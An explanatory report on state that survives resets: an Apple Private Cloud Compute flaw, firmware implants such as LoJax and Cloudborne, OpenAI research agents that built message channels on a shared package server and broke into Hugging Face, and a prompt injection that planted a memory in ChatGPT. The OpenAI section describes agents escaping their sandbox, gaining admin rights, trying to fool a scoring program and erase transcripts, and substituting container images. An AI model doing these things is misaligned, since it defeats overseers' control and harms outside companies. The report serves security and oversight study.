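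The flaw was in `darwin-init`, the first ordinary program to run after the kernel starts. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains that this program downloads and installs software packages, then restarts the node's other programs. It runs as root, the account with full administrator rights, before the usual security services have loaded. Selmanaj found that `darwin-init` didn't properly check the destinations of a package's files, so someone who controlled a package could make it write files elsewhere on the data volume.

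An ordinary user couldn't do this by sending a prompt. Apple wrote in MITRE's (2026) public vulnerability record that an attacker would need "a privileged network position", which means control over part of the network that the node uses.

In a test, Selmanaj planted a settings file that made the node's logging service send its records to an outside computer. The records included the names of the apps making requests, request identifiers, the number of tokens in prompts and answers, and response times. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written summary, states that the text of prompts and answers did not leak. But token counts reveal roughly how long a prompt was, and Apple's source code reportedly marks some of the leaked values as unsuitable for public logs.

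Cyber Security News reports that planted files could survive a *userspace reboot*, which restarts ordinary programs but leaves the kernel running. `darwin-init` triggered this kind of reboot when it finished its work. The files would not survive a full reboot, because the Secure Enclave then discards the data volume's key.

| Event | What the node clears | Would the planted file remain? |
|---|---|---|
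| A request ends | That request's data | Yes |
| Userspace reboot | Running programs | Yes, according to reports of the test |
| Full reboot, including the Secure Enclave | Everything on the data volume | No, if Apple's erasure works as designed |

The last answer is an inference from Apple's design, not a reported test result. If it is right, the flaw let an intruder's changes last until the next full reboot, so their duration depended on how often Apple rebooted its nodes. Rebooting would not have fixed the flaw, because `darwin-init` would have run again at the next start, and an attacker who still controlled that part of the network could have planted the file again.

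Selmanaj reportedly found that attestation covered the approved software but not files on the data volume that could change how that software behaved. A node with the planted file would then have produced the same software measurements as a clean one, so the user's device might not have detected the problem. Under Apple's design, the list of approved code would still have blocked a new program on the data volume, but the planted file took effect through an approved program that read it and applied its settings. Red Hat's sealed images leave a similar gap in `/etc`.

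Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. It says it improved the checking of file paths but mentions no change to what attestation covers, so another way of writing to the data volume might have the same effect.

Apple classed the problem as a leak of sensitive information. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and rated its effect on integrity as "none". The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with a test in which an outsider wrote files as root. CISA recorded no known exploitation when the flaw became public.

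Selmanaj received $150,000. In 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* listed that amount as the maximum reward for obtaining users' data from a privileged network position. The top reward, $1 million, was for taking control of a node remotely.

### What outsiders can inspect

Selmanaj tested the flaw only in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Anyone with a suitable Mac can use it to check the log's consistency, download the files for each release, start a release and modify it. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the logging service that Selmanaj redirected. Apple intended this openness to help outsiders find flaws, and it let Selmanaj find a serious one without access to a real node.

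Apple had to adapt the kernel and the boot process for the research environment, though it says that ordinary programs run exactly as they do on a real node. Researchers can run demonstration models in it, but they can't learn from these how the production model behaves.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the real service from the client side. They turned off security protections on a Mac so that they could send their own requests, and found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests, and repeating selected requests gave the same results. This is some evidence that nothing carries over from one request to the next, but it can't rule out stored data, because a server could save a prompt without using it in an answer.

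They also found that the service did not always behave as documented. Devices use two kinds of token to show they may use the service, one long-lived and one meant for a single request. The researchers could use some single-request tokens two to five times. When they blanked out the signature on a long-lived token, the node still accepted it. Apple's published code contains a check for that signature, but the check was apparently not active. An attacker would still need a valid single-request token, so this didn't open the service to everyone, but it shows that reading the source code may not reveal what a running node does.

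Apple acknowledged these reports and clarified its documentation. It did not change the protocol or the checks.

Users may also rely for up to 90 days on software that no independent researcher has had a chance to inspect. Apple promises to publish a release's files within 90 days of adding it to the log, or once the relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. In the meantime, the log shows the release's hash, and a device will accept a node running that release.

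### Rebuilding the software from its source

Apple publishes compiled programs but only part of their source code. Machine code is much harder to read than source code, especially without *symbols*, the names programmers gave to functions and variables. Dittmar and colleagues found no symbols in the programs they studied.

A *reproducible build* would help, because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Researchers could then read the source, compile it and compare the hash with the one in an attestation report. Tails offers reproducible builds of its live system, but Apple does not offer them for Private Cloud Compute. Even where Apple has published source code, outsiders cannot use this test to check whether the program on a node came from it.

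The problem is common. In *They don't care about this* (September 2026), Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues studied 115 projects that use trusted hardware from Intel and AMD, and could reproduce only ten. They couldn't test 88 of the projects because the developers had not published both the source code and a finished version to compare with. They reproduced seven of the other 27 using public instructions, and three more after the developers supplied missing information.

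Small differences could cause a mismatch. Microsoft's CCF system matched only when the researchers compiled it in a folder with the same path as the developers' own. Protected versions of MongoDB and NGINX, two widely used server programs, could never match because each build created a new security certificate and put it in the measured file.

None of the three projects that used Intel TDX, which Apple uses on Google Cloud, was reproducible. Three projects are too few to judge the technology by, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between the type of hardware and reproducibility. The choice of build tools mattered more. Three of the seven commercial projects that used tools designed for reproducible builds were reproducible.

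Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers. Ten said they did not prioritise or consider reproducibility in their work, but five of the 12 called it essential for security. One developer described it as an assumption rather than a feature: "So if this assumption breaks, then our system breaks."

### Approved software that keeps a copy

A perfect match between source code and program does not establish what the program does with people's data. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) considers Apple Reference Image, a feature Apple introduced in September 2026 to show that a photograph came from a real camera. The phone sends the raw image to Private Cloud Compute, which must decrypt the image to check it and produce the finished picture.

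Husain and Nguyen wrote two small server programs and added both to a test log. Both resized photographs and returned them, but the second also secretly saved a *gradient*, the set of adjustments that a neural network would make to its weights after seeing one example. For one unit in the network's first layer, the gradient for the weights is

weight gradient = bias gradient × x

where x is the image as a list of numbers and the bias is an extra number that the unit adds to its total. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives back x, so someone with this apparently technical data has a copy of the picture. At 64 by 64 pixels, with three colours and four bytes per value, it takes up

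64 × 64 × 3 × 4 bytes = 49,152 bytes

The test client accepted both programs and received identical pictures from them for all 27 photographs. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, so the check worked. The check identified which program was running, but no one had configured it to reject the second one.

The researchers ran the test on their own simple servers, and it is not evidence that Apple trains on users' photographs. On Apple's system, the second program would also have to appear in the public log, where researchers could eventually examine it. If it saved the gradient only to a node's data volume, the next full reboot would make the copy unreadable. A copy that had already left the node would survive, so Husain and Nguyen recommend giving the photo program only temporary memory and blocking its storage and outgoing connections unless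 independent auditors approve them.

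## Firmware that stays changed after a server is wiped

Apple's nodes discard the disk's encryption key at every full reboot, which makes old data unreadable. This doesn't affect the motherboard's flash chip, which stores the firmware. An intruder who alters this chip can put files back on the disk after every reset.

### An implant in the motherboard

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes malware that did this to Windows computers. ESET believed it was the first UEFI implant found on a victim's machine and linked it to Sednit, a hacking group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, whose targets in this case were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

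The group borrowed the idea from LoJack, an anti-theft program. A thief may wipe a stolen laptop, so manufacturers put part of LoJack in the firmware, which could reinstall the rest. Sednit altered an old copy of the program to contact its own servers and wrote a firmware driver to install it:

1. On a computer that Sednit already controlled, one tool copied the contents of the flash chip to a file.
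2. A second tool added the malicious driver to the copy and wrote the result back to the chip.
3. At every start, the firmware loaded the driver. Just before the firmware chose a device to boot from, the driver wrote two programs to the Windows disk and changed one letter in a Windows setting, so that Windows would run one of them.
4. That program set up the altered LoJack to run at each start, then changed the setting back.

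Reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk didn't help, because the driver wrote the files again at the next start. The owner had to rewrite the flash chip or replace the motherboard. An ordinary firmware upgrade would remove the driver only if it overwrote the whole firmware area of the chip.

Intel's chipsets have locks that prevent programs from writing to the flash chip, but the firmware has to turn them on. Sednit's tool could bypass an older lock by exploiting a timing flaw, but it stopped if it detected the newer one. ESET confirmed the implant on one machine and concluded that the machine either had misconfigured firmware or used a chipset design from before about 2008.

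Secure Boot would not have stopped LoJax, because it does not check programs stored in the flash chip, only those loaded from elsewhere, such as the boot loader on the disk.

### What altered firmware can do to an intact image

LoJax needed a Windows disk to write to, so it would not have affected a live CD session on a computer without one. But malicious firmware can tamper with a boot image without changing the disc, because firmware loads the first programs into memory and can alter them there.

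*Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a presentation by the firmware security company Binarly, outlines how a program called redlotus-rs takes over Windows this way. It first exploits a flaw in the firmware. It then loads the Windows boot manager, alters it in memory, and uses each program it controls to alter the next, until the Windows kernel runs the intruder's code. The files on the disk can stay as Microsoft published them.

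The same approach could work against a Linux kernel on a finalised disc, and the disc would still pass a hash check on another computer. An altered kernel could also skip its dm-verity checks, so the hash tree would no longer protect the weights.

Firmware settings are another weak point because they include the order in which the motherboard tries boot devices. An intruder who changes that order can make the machine start from a different disk, bypassing the read-only image without altering it.

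Altered firmware can also falsify the boot record. In ordinary measured boot, the first instructions in the flash chip hash the rest of the firmware and send the result to the TPM. The TPM can't read the flash chip itself, so if an intruder replaces those first instructions, the new ones can send the hash of the original firmware, followed by the hashes of the original boot loader and kernel. The TPM would then sign a report that matches the approved values. Confidential virtual machines depend less on the motherboard's firmware because the processor measures them itself.

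### A rented server that kept its old firmware

Some cloud providers rent out whole physical servers, a service called *bare metal*. The customer fully controls the machine, and the provider wipes it before renting it to someone else. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) tested whether one provider's wipe included the *baseboard management controller*.

This controller is a small separate computer on the server's motherboard. Administrators use it to restart a server or reinstall its operating system remotely, even when that system isn't running. It can read the server's memory and files and rewrite the server's firmware. Software on the server can also send it commands through internal channels that don't require a password. The controller's own signature check is therefore the main obstacle to installing altered firmware on it, and Eclypsium, a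 firmware security company, found that some controllers had no such check.

The researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer service, choosing a data centre with few machines of that type to improve their chances of getting the same one back. They recorded the server's serial numbers. The controller already had the latest firmware. They changed one bit in a comment in one of the firmware's text files, where it would have no effect, and installed the altered copy. They also added an extra administrator account to the controller. Then they returned the server and rented others until they received one with the same serial number.

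IBM had removed the extra account, but the changed bit was still there. The controller also kept its old logs and root password. IBM's process evidently cleaned up some of the controller's settings without rewriting its software. The next customer could have read the logs for signs of what the previous one had done, and a former customer who knew the password could have regained control more easily.

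The researchers named the problem Cloudborne and wrote that it was common to many providers, though they tested only IBM. Their change was harmless, so the test shows only that an implant could have reached the next customer.

Eclypsium reported the problem to IBM on 6 September 2018. IBM published a notice on 25 February 2019, a day before Eclypsium's report came out. Barth, in *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*, quotes IBM as saying that it would rewrite every controller with factory firmware before the server went to another customer, including controllers that reported up-to-date firmware. Including them matters because changing a bit in a comment doesn't alter the version number.

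Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud on the morning of 26 February. IBM had promised to rewrite the firmware between customers, not immediately, so the report doesn't necessarily contradict that promise.

IBM rated the flaw low severity. It said that the controller's limited processing power and memory made attacks difficult, that each customer's controllers were on a separate private network, and that it had found no sign of exploitation. Eclypsium scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, because of how much of the server the controller can reach. Eclypsium's argument is stronger for resets, because a program needs little processing power to change what a server loads.

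### Which chips a boot record covers

A computer may contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with their own changeable firmware, according to the draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017). The main ones in an AI server are below.

| Component | What its firmware does | Does ordinary measured boot cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard flash chip | Starts the machine and loads the boot image | Yes, but altered firmware can report a false hash |
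| Management controller | Lets administrators control and reinstall the server remotely | Usually not |
| Network card | Sends and receives data | Only code that the main processor runs at start-up |
| GPU | Manages the chip that runs the model | Only code that the main processor runs at start-up |
| Drives and their controllers | Store and return data | No, only the boot programs read from them |
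| Power supply and fans | Control power and cooling | No |

Network cards and GPUs can have two kinds of firmware. The server's main processor runs the first kind, the *expansion ROM*, during start-up, and measured boot records it. A processor on the card runs the second kind, which measured boot normally doesn't record. Someone who altered the second kind on a network card could copy or change the server's traffic.

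A drive with altered firmware could return data that differs from what the operator stored. dm-verity would detect this if the kernel checked every read. An operator has to rely on the GPU's own signed report for evidence about the GPU's firmware.

### Protecting, detecting and recovering

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), the final version of NIST's guidance, recommends that manufacturers protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them quickly and securely. The draft limits recovery to the firmware and its essential settings, such as the boot order.

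NIST grades whole machines at three levels, according to the firmware maker AMI. A *protected* machine resists changes but may be unable to repair itself, a *recoverable* one can detect and repair damage, and a *resilient* one meets all the guidelines. Every critical device must qualify, so one drive that can't restore its firmware could keep a server out of the top grade. TechTarget notes that a disk controller may need a means of recovery separate from the motherboard's.

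Manufacturers can build the first instructions a chip runs into its circuits as read-only memory, so nobody can rewrite them. These instructions check the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. This code must be short and very carefully tested, because any mistake in it is permanent.

Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013, similarly moves the first check from the flash chip to the processor. ESET says that a properly configured Boot Guard would have kept the LoJax victim's computer from starting. This would have stopped the implant, but somebody would still have had to repair the firmware.

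Many servers have a separate chip that starts first and keeps the main processor and the management controller off while it checks the firmware in their flash chips. If a signature is wrong, the chip can restore a protected copy of the firmware, often called the *golden image*, before letting the server start. *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, an article in Electronic Design, describes this kind of design as a way to follow NIST's guidelines. According to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, many customers add a chip because the protection built into the main processor covers too little. Eclypsium points to Project Cerberus, an openly published specification for such a system.

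Restoring the golden image can bring back a known flaw, as rolling back to an old server image can, so the manufacturer has to update the golden image without letting an intruder change it too.

IBM's remedy was to rewrite the firmware between customers, but the value of doing so depends on what does the writing. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), written for Binarly, examined Supermicro servers on which the controller's running firmware supplied the key used to check its replacement. Altered firmware could report a successful update without installing the new copy. A provider gets a stronger guarantee if a separate chip or an external device writes to the flash and reads it back. Eclypsium also advises providers to delete the logs and make sure no password passes from one customer to the next.

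**Keeping workloads away from devices.** A customer who rents a virtual machine has to break out of it before reaching the motherboard or the management controller. This isolation comes closest to what Babcock and colleagues required for a secure reset. An agent with administrator rights on a physical server has far more opportunity to reach these devices. In *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities*, Supermicro acknowledges a 2019 flaw in two controller chips, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, that let the server read and write any part of the controller's memory.

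GPUs are harder to isolate because operators often give virtual machines direct access to them for speed. The GPU's own checks on updates may then be all that prevents software in the virtual machine from altering the GPU's firmware.

### Flaws in current firmware

These protections are themselves software, and firmware contains a lot of it. Matrosov and Pagani decompiled programs into C and counted the lines. They found 8.9 million lines in a management controller's software and 6.5 million in a standard Linux kernel.

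Binarly has collected 80,000 UEFI firmware images, released over more than ten years by every major manufacturer. It found at least one high-severity flaw in 98% of the images released in 2025, although the average number of flaws per image is falling. About a quarter of the device models Binarly tracks had received no new firmware for two years, so their owners may never get a fix.

The collection covers computers in general, not AI servers specifically, and Binarly sells tools for finding these flaws. Many high-severity flaws also require administrator rights, so an outsider can't necessarily use them. That is less reassuring for an operator worried about an agent that already has those rights.

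Firmware fixes can also fail. In January 2025, Supermicro released a fix for a flaw, found by NVIDIA's security researchers, that let someone with administrator access to a management controller install altered firmware despite the signature check. Binarly bypassed that fix, then a second one released in September. Ivanov (2026) confirmed in *Have you patched?* that a third set of fixes, released in January 2026, worked. However, Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys. On one of the two boards tested, the new check also ran in a less protected part of the controller, where an intruder with full control of the controller might be able to bypass it.

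That board also had a feature for verifying the controller's firmware, starting from the hardware. Ivanov found in 2025 that the feature checked only the boot loader, so the controller still ran an altered kernel. Both boards are for general-purpose servers, and the tests don't establish that Supermicro's GPU servers had the same flaws.

Other manufacturers have had similar problems. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the security company runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei, Supermicro and others. runZero also found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. The following month, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source system for management controllers, including one that let an attacker bypass the login. IBM's *Security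 Bulletin* describes another 2026 flaw, in the update process for its Power servers' controllers. An attacker had to be logged in as an administrator to use it.

One recently discovered flaw affects servers during the reset itself. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes the flaw, which is in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server firmware is based. Data centres often reinstall servers by having the firmware fetch a boot image over the network. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), an attacker who can reach a server during this step can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory. This at least crashes the start-up, and an attacker who knows the exact firmware version may be able to run code before the operating system loads.

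AI models at Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently. Google's engineers used it to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. Nobody has reported a real attack, but Anthropic warns that the fix could take months to reach servers already in use.

Until then, a server goes through the vulnerable step every time it resets over the network, which is 24 times a day if it restarts every hour. Operators can avoid this by starting the server from a local read-only drive, or reduce the risk by keeping other machines off the network that delivers the boot image.

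## OpenAI's disposable sandboxes and the package server they shared

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI gave every run its own container, but the agents left messages for each other on a server that the containers shared. OpenAI had rebuilt that server on 6 July, before the break-in, but agents had a new message channel less than three days later.

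### Separate containers, one package server

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research system that put each training or test run in an isolated container, where an agent could execute commands and install software. OpenAI ran an internal package server, using JFrog's Artifactory, so that agents could install packages without contacting public sites directly. The server fetched packages from public sources and kept copies for later requests. Many runs logged in to it with the same credentials, which also let them store files there.

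Discarding a container removed everything inside it, but files that the agent had put on the package server stayed there, and agents in other containers could read them. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had asked researchers to isolate neighbouring tests or reset them together, but this setup did neither.

### Notes left for other runs

The first known case of an agent writing its own file to the server dates from 20 April 2026. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and the attempt left a file there.

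On 12 May, an agent made the first request to other agents. It needed a protein database file that was missing from its container and reasoned that another agent might have a copy, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents exploring the server found notes like this and added their own. The shared credentials allowed them to do this without exploiting a flaw.

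By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information in the notes. At about that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. In late June, agents gained administrator rights on the server, created a permanent account and installed plug-ins that ran their commands. Responders investigating an alert on 27 June traced it to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July, and responders found the account and the plug-ins the next day.

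### Sixty-three hours after the rebuild

OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and brought a rebuilt one online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It also removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the faulty functions that agents had exploited and limited the kinds of request they could make. OpenAI's timeline gives 16:01 on 8 July for the first confirmed message on the new server:

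6 July, 01:16 → 8 July, 16:01 = 62 hours 45 minutes

The agents needed less time than that, because OpenAI had paused its cybersecurity tests until 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied records of the agents that used the main channel. The earliest of these agents started at around 21:00 on 7 July, about 19 hours before OpenAI's first confirmed message. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

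Wijk and colleagues date the main channel from about 23:00 on 8 July, seven hours later than OpenAI does. The agent that started the channel had discovered at the earlier time that it could create folders on the server, so OpenAI may be counting from that first test and Wijk and colleagues from the first message. Wijk and colleagues also found a smaller channel that was in use by 17:00.

On the main channel, agents wrote messages in folder names. Creating a folder took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so the new restrictions didn't prevent it. OpenAI had cleared the server and repaired particular faults, but every agent could still write to it and read what the others wrote. Like a live CD with a flawed browser, the rebuilt server started without the intruders' changes but with a weakness they could use again.

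Blocking uploads would not have been enough either, because anyone who can make a request can write to a shared cache that stores new requests. The server kept copies of what agents requested, and other agents could see the list. Before anyone had sent a message, agents had noticed from this list that others were working alongside them. The smaller channel used only requests for pages with invented names, which the server recorded.

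Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on the main channel between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are estimates, partly because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to sort most of the material.

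The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. Unable to solve their tasks as intended, agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that program.

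### Resets during the attack

Containers also crashed and reset while the agents were running, with waves of these failures between 9 and 12 July. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the package server. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Others began backing up their notes to the server so they could recover them after a reset.

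Agents also used the channel to pass on work before their runs ended. The agent that started the channel had a limited budget. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings, and the new agent went on to direct projects involving hundreds of agents.

Some agents tried to cause a reset because it would erase the most recent part of their transcripts. They believed, wrongly, that the scoring program would read the transcripts and disqualify them for having seen the answer. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, though a successful attempt could have erased the evidence. They estimate that resets erased the records of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after joining the channel. Operators who reset a system because it has misbehaved therefore need to copy its records elsewhere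 first, as OpenAI did with the old server's storage.

Agents also tried to change what a reset would load. The package server supplied container images, including those for the programs that agents were assigned to attack. From 9 July, agents got the server to store an image of their own under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's system had then created or restarted a container using that name, it could have run the agents' image. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A system that requests images by hash instead of by name would reject the substitute.

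The server's cache also passed material from one model's runs to another's. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read. They used these to create new administrator credentials and regain control of the server. They didn't need a hidden program on the server, so a search for malware could have missed the problem. A rebuild has to replace the server's keys as well as its files.

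### What the July rebuild removed

Replacing an agent's container left three kinds of state alone. Rebuilding the package server on 6 July dealt with one of them.

| What new containers did not clear | Example | Did the rebuild remove it? | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the shared server | Notes, an administrator account, plug-ins | Yes, according to OpenAI | Wipe the server and change its keys |
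| Access and data on outside systems | Files and programs placed on Hugging Face in May | No | The owners delete the data and cancel the access |
| Habits learned in training | Looking for ways to contact other agents | No | Train the model further or use different weights |

The "yes" in the first row relies on OpenAI's statement to Wijk and colleagues that the switch to a new, empty server erased every earlier message. They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and couldn't check this claim. If old messages had survived, they would explain the new channel more simply than anything the model learned in training. The agents' behaviour supports OpenAI's account, since many expressed surprise at finding the channel and they developed its conventions over several days.

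OpenAI's timeline also mentions a second package server, on which agents exchanged messages on 17 June. It doesn't say what happened to that one.

### Access and data on other companies' systems

On 26 May, agents with some internet access found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally made public. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and run a small program on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, and the runs involved were unrelated. But no rebuild at OpenAI could remove anything those agents left on Hugging Face.

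The agents left much more behind in July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for other services. They kept tools, credentials and stolen data in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it to reach the internet. Some agents copied private data into public Hugging Face datasets, where other agents could fetch it.

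None of this depended on a particular container. An agent could post a working password to the channel, and agents in later runs could use it until Hugging Face stopped accepting it. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

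Agents had also copied the package server's signing key to an external site. The copy would have stayed useful after any rebuild that kept the same key, as a stolen SSH host key would.

### How strong is the link to training?

According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new channel in July ran on an internal research model that was trained while the first channel existed. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things, and did not intend to release it. After the rebuild, the agents' notes were gone from the server, but the model's weights were unchanged.

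Reinforcement learning could have produced the habit. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If one agent leaves an answer on a shared server and another finds it and scores well, the adjustment makes the model more likely to search shared servers for messages, even though no developer asked for this. The habit carries over to the next task even if the answer is useless there.

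OpenAI looked for such cases by reviewing the model's written reasoning from past training. It found that agents sometimes wrote notes to shared systems, as a memory aid or a test, and that agents that found these notes inferred that other agents were present. In rare cases, agents learned to communicate this way even without the official collaboration tool. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. Attempts to explore and exploit the surrounding systems also increased over part of a run.

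OpenAI concludes that this training "likely" made the idea of using the package server as a message board more obvious, and that the July behaviour is "consistent with" the trend. Both claims are reasonable, but they don't establish that exposure to the first channel caused the use of the second.

The agents that wrote the first notes in May had no earlier message board to learn from, so a model can start one without an example to copy. OpenAI suspects that the habit of improvising them began with training on its official collaboration tool. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to do this since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done the same.

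The agent that started the main July channel also seems to have worked out the idea from its circumstances. It spent seven hours on its task, concluded it was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and then asked them for help. It didn't know that other agents had already set up a smaller channel that day. A learned habit could explain why agents invented the idea twice within hours, but so could copies of one capable model facing the same obstacle.

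OpenAI could test whether training led to the new channel by giving the same tasks and the same kind of server to a version of the model saved before the first notes appeared. If that version rarely set up a channel, the evidence that training was responsible would be much stronger. The report describes no such test. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they had no access to the main model. So far, there is good evidence that serious unauthorised communication increased during training, but much weaker evidence that the new channel would not have appeared without that training.

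The habit also depends on how the model is run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced the simpler set-up it uses for research models with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The experiment measured attacks, not messages, but it suggests that an operator can suppress some learned behaviour without changing the weights. A reset would then have to restore the instructions as well as the weights, because restoring the weights alone could bring the behaviour back.

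### OpenAI's remedies

After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests, reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the affected cluster along with its database and storage. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. This time they didn't return the package server to service. They blocked the research containers' access to it and later removed it from that environment.

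OpenAI shut down the whole family of related models, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and moved the saved weights to restricted storage. It didn't report returning the model to an earlier version.

The longer-term plan is mostly about isolation, monitoring and training:

- High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace the services those machines can still reach.
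- Monitoring software reads agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI says that this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- Training will penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently and prepare models for messages from unverified sources. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training.

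The plan does not include regular resets of shared services or checks of a restored system against a recorded state. The closest item is a promise to clarify who may approve restoring a system after an incident.

Regular resets would have helped less against this attack than isolation. Within three hours of the first message on the main channel, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many agents ran side by side for days, so they could have reposted everything important after a nightly wipe. A wipe works better against messages between runs that don't overlap. If OpenAI had cleared the server and changed its keys every night, the agents of 19 July would probably not have found usable key material from earlier runs.

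Neither measure changes what a model has learned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's training measures are meant to address this, but its report gives no results for them yet. Withdrawing a model also requires finding every copy of its weights. OpenAI reported that the model family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another saved version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

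## Long-term memory in AI agents

OpenAI's agents improvised a memory on a shared package server, but many commercial agents have one built in. This built-in memory keeps selected files through a restart, like the Persistent Storage on a Tails USB stick, so any false or malicious entries in those files also survive.

### What agents save and how it comes back

In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a session starts with nothing from earlier ones unless the developer attaches a *memory store*, a collection of text documents. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the store appears as a folder in the session's sandbox, and the service adds a note with its location to the model's instructions. When the agent opens a file in the folder, the text becomes part of the model's input. Anything the agent writes there is saved to the store, where later sessions can read it.

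Developers can also keep the files on their own systems. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model sends requests to read or write files, and the developer's application carries them out. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else, so the model can read a planted note before it starts work.

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It selects whatever seems relevant to the current request. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact completely has to find and delete every copy.

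| What the system saves | Where it is | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on a project | Files in a memory store or on the developer's systems | The agent opens them |
| Facts about the user | The user's account | The service adds relevant ones to the model's input |
| Documents and emails | The account or a connected app | The service looks up relevant passages |
| Skills and scripts | Files, or records of steps that worked before | The agent reads or runs them |
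| Learned adapters | Files on the model server | The server loads them with the weights |

All of these forms of memory return to the model's input as text, except adapters and scripts that the agent runs directly. An operator can read that text, but a model may follow an instruction in it as if it came from the user. An adapter adds nothing to the input that an operator could inspect.

### A web page that planted a memory in ChatGPT

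*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, describes an early attack on this kind of memory. A user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT followed them and saved to its memory an instruction to send all future messages to the attacker.

The memory exploited an older flaw. ChatGPT could display images from other websites, and the address in an image request can carry text. In each new conversation, the app requested an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies in the address. Starting a new chat didn't stop this, because ChatGPT loaded the memory again.

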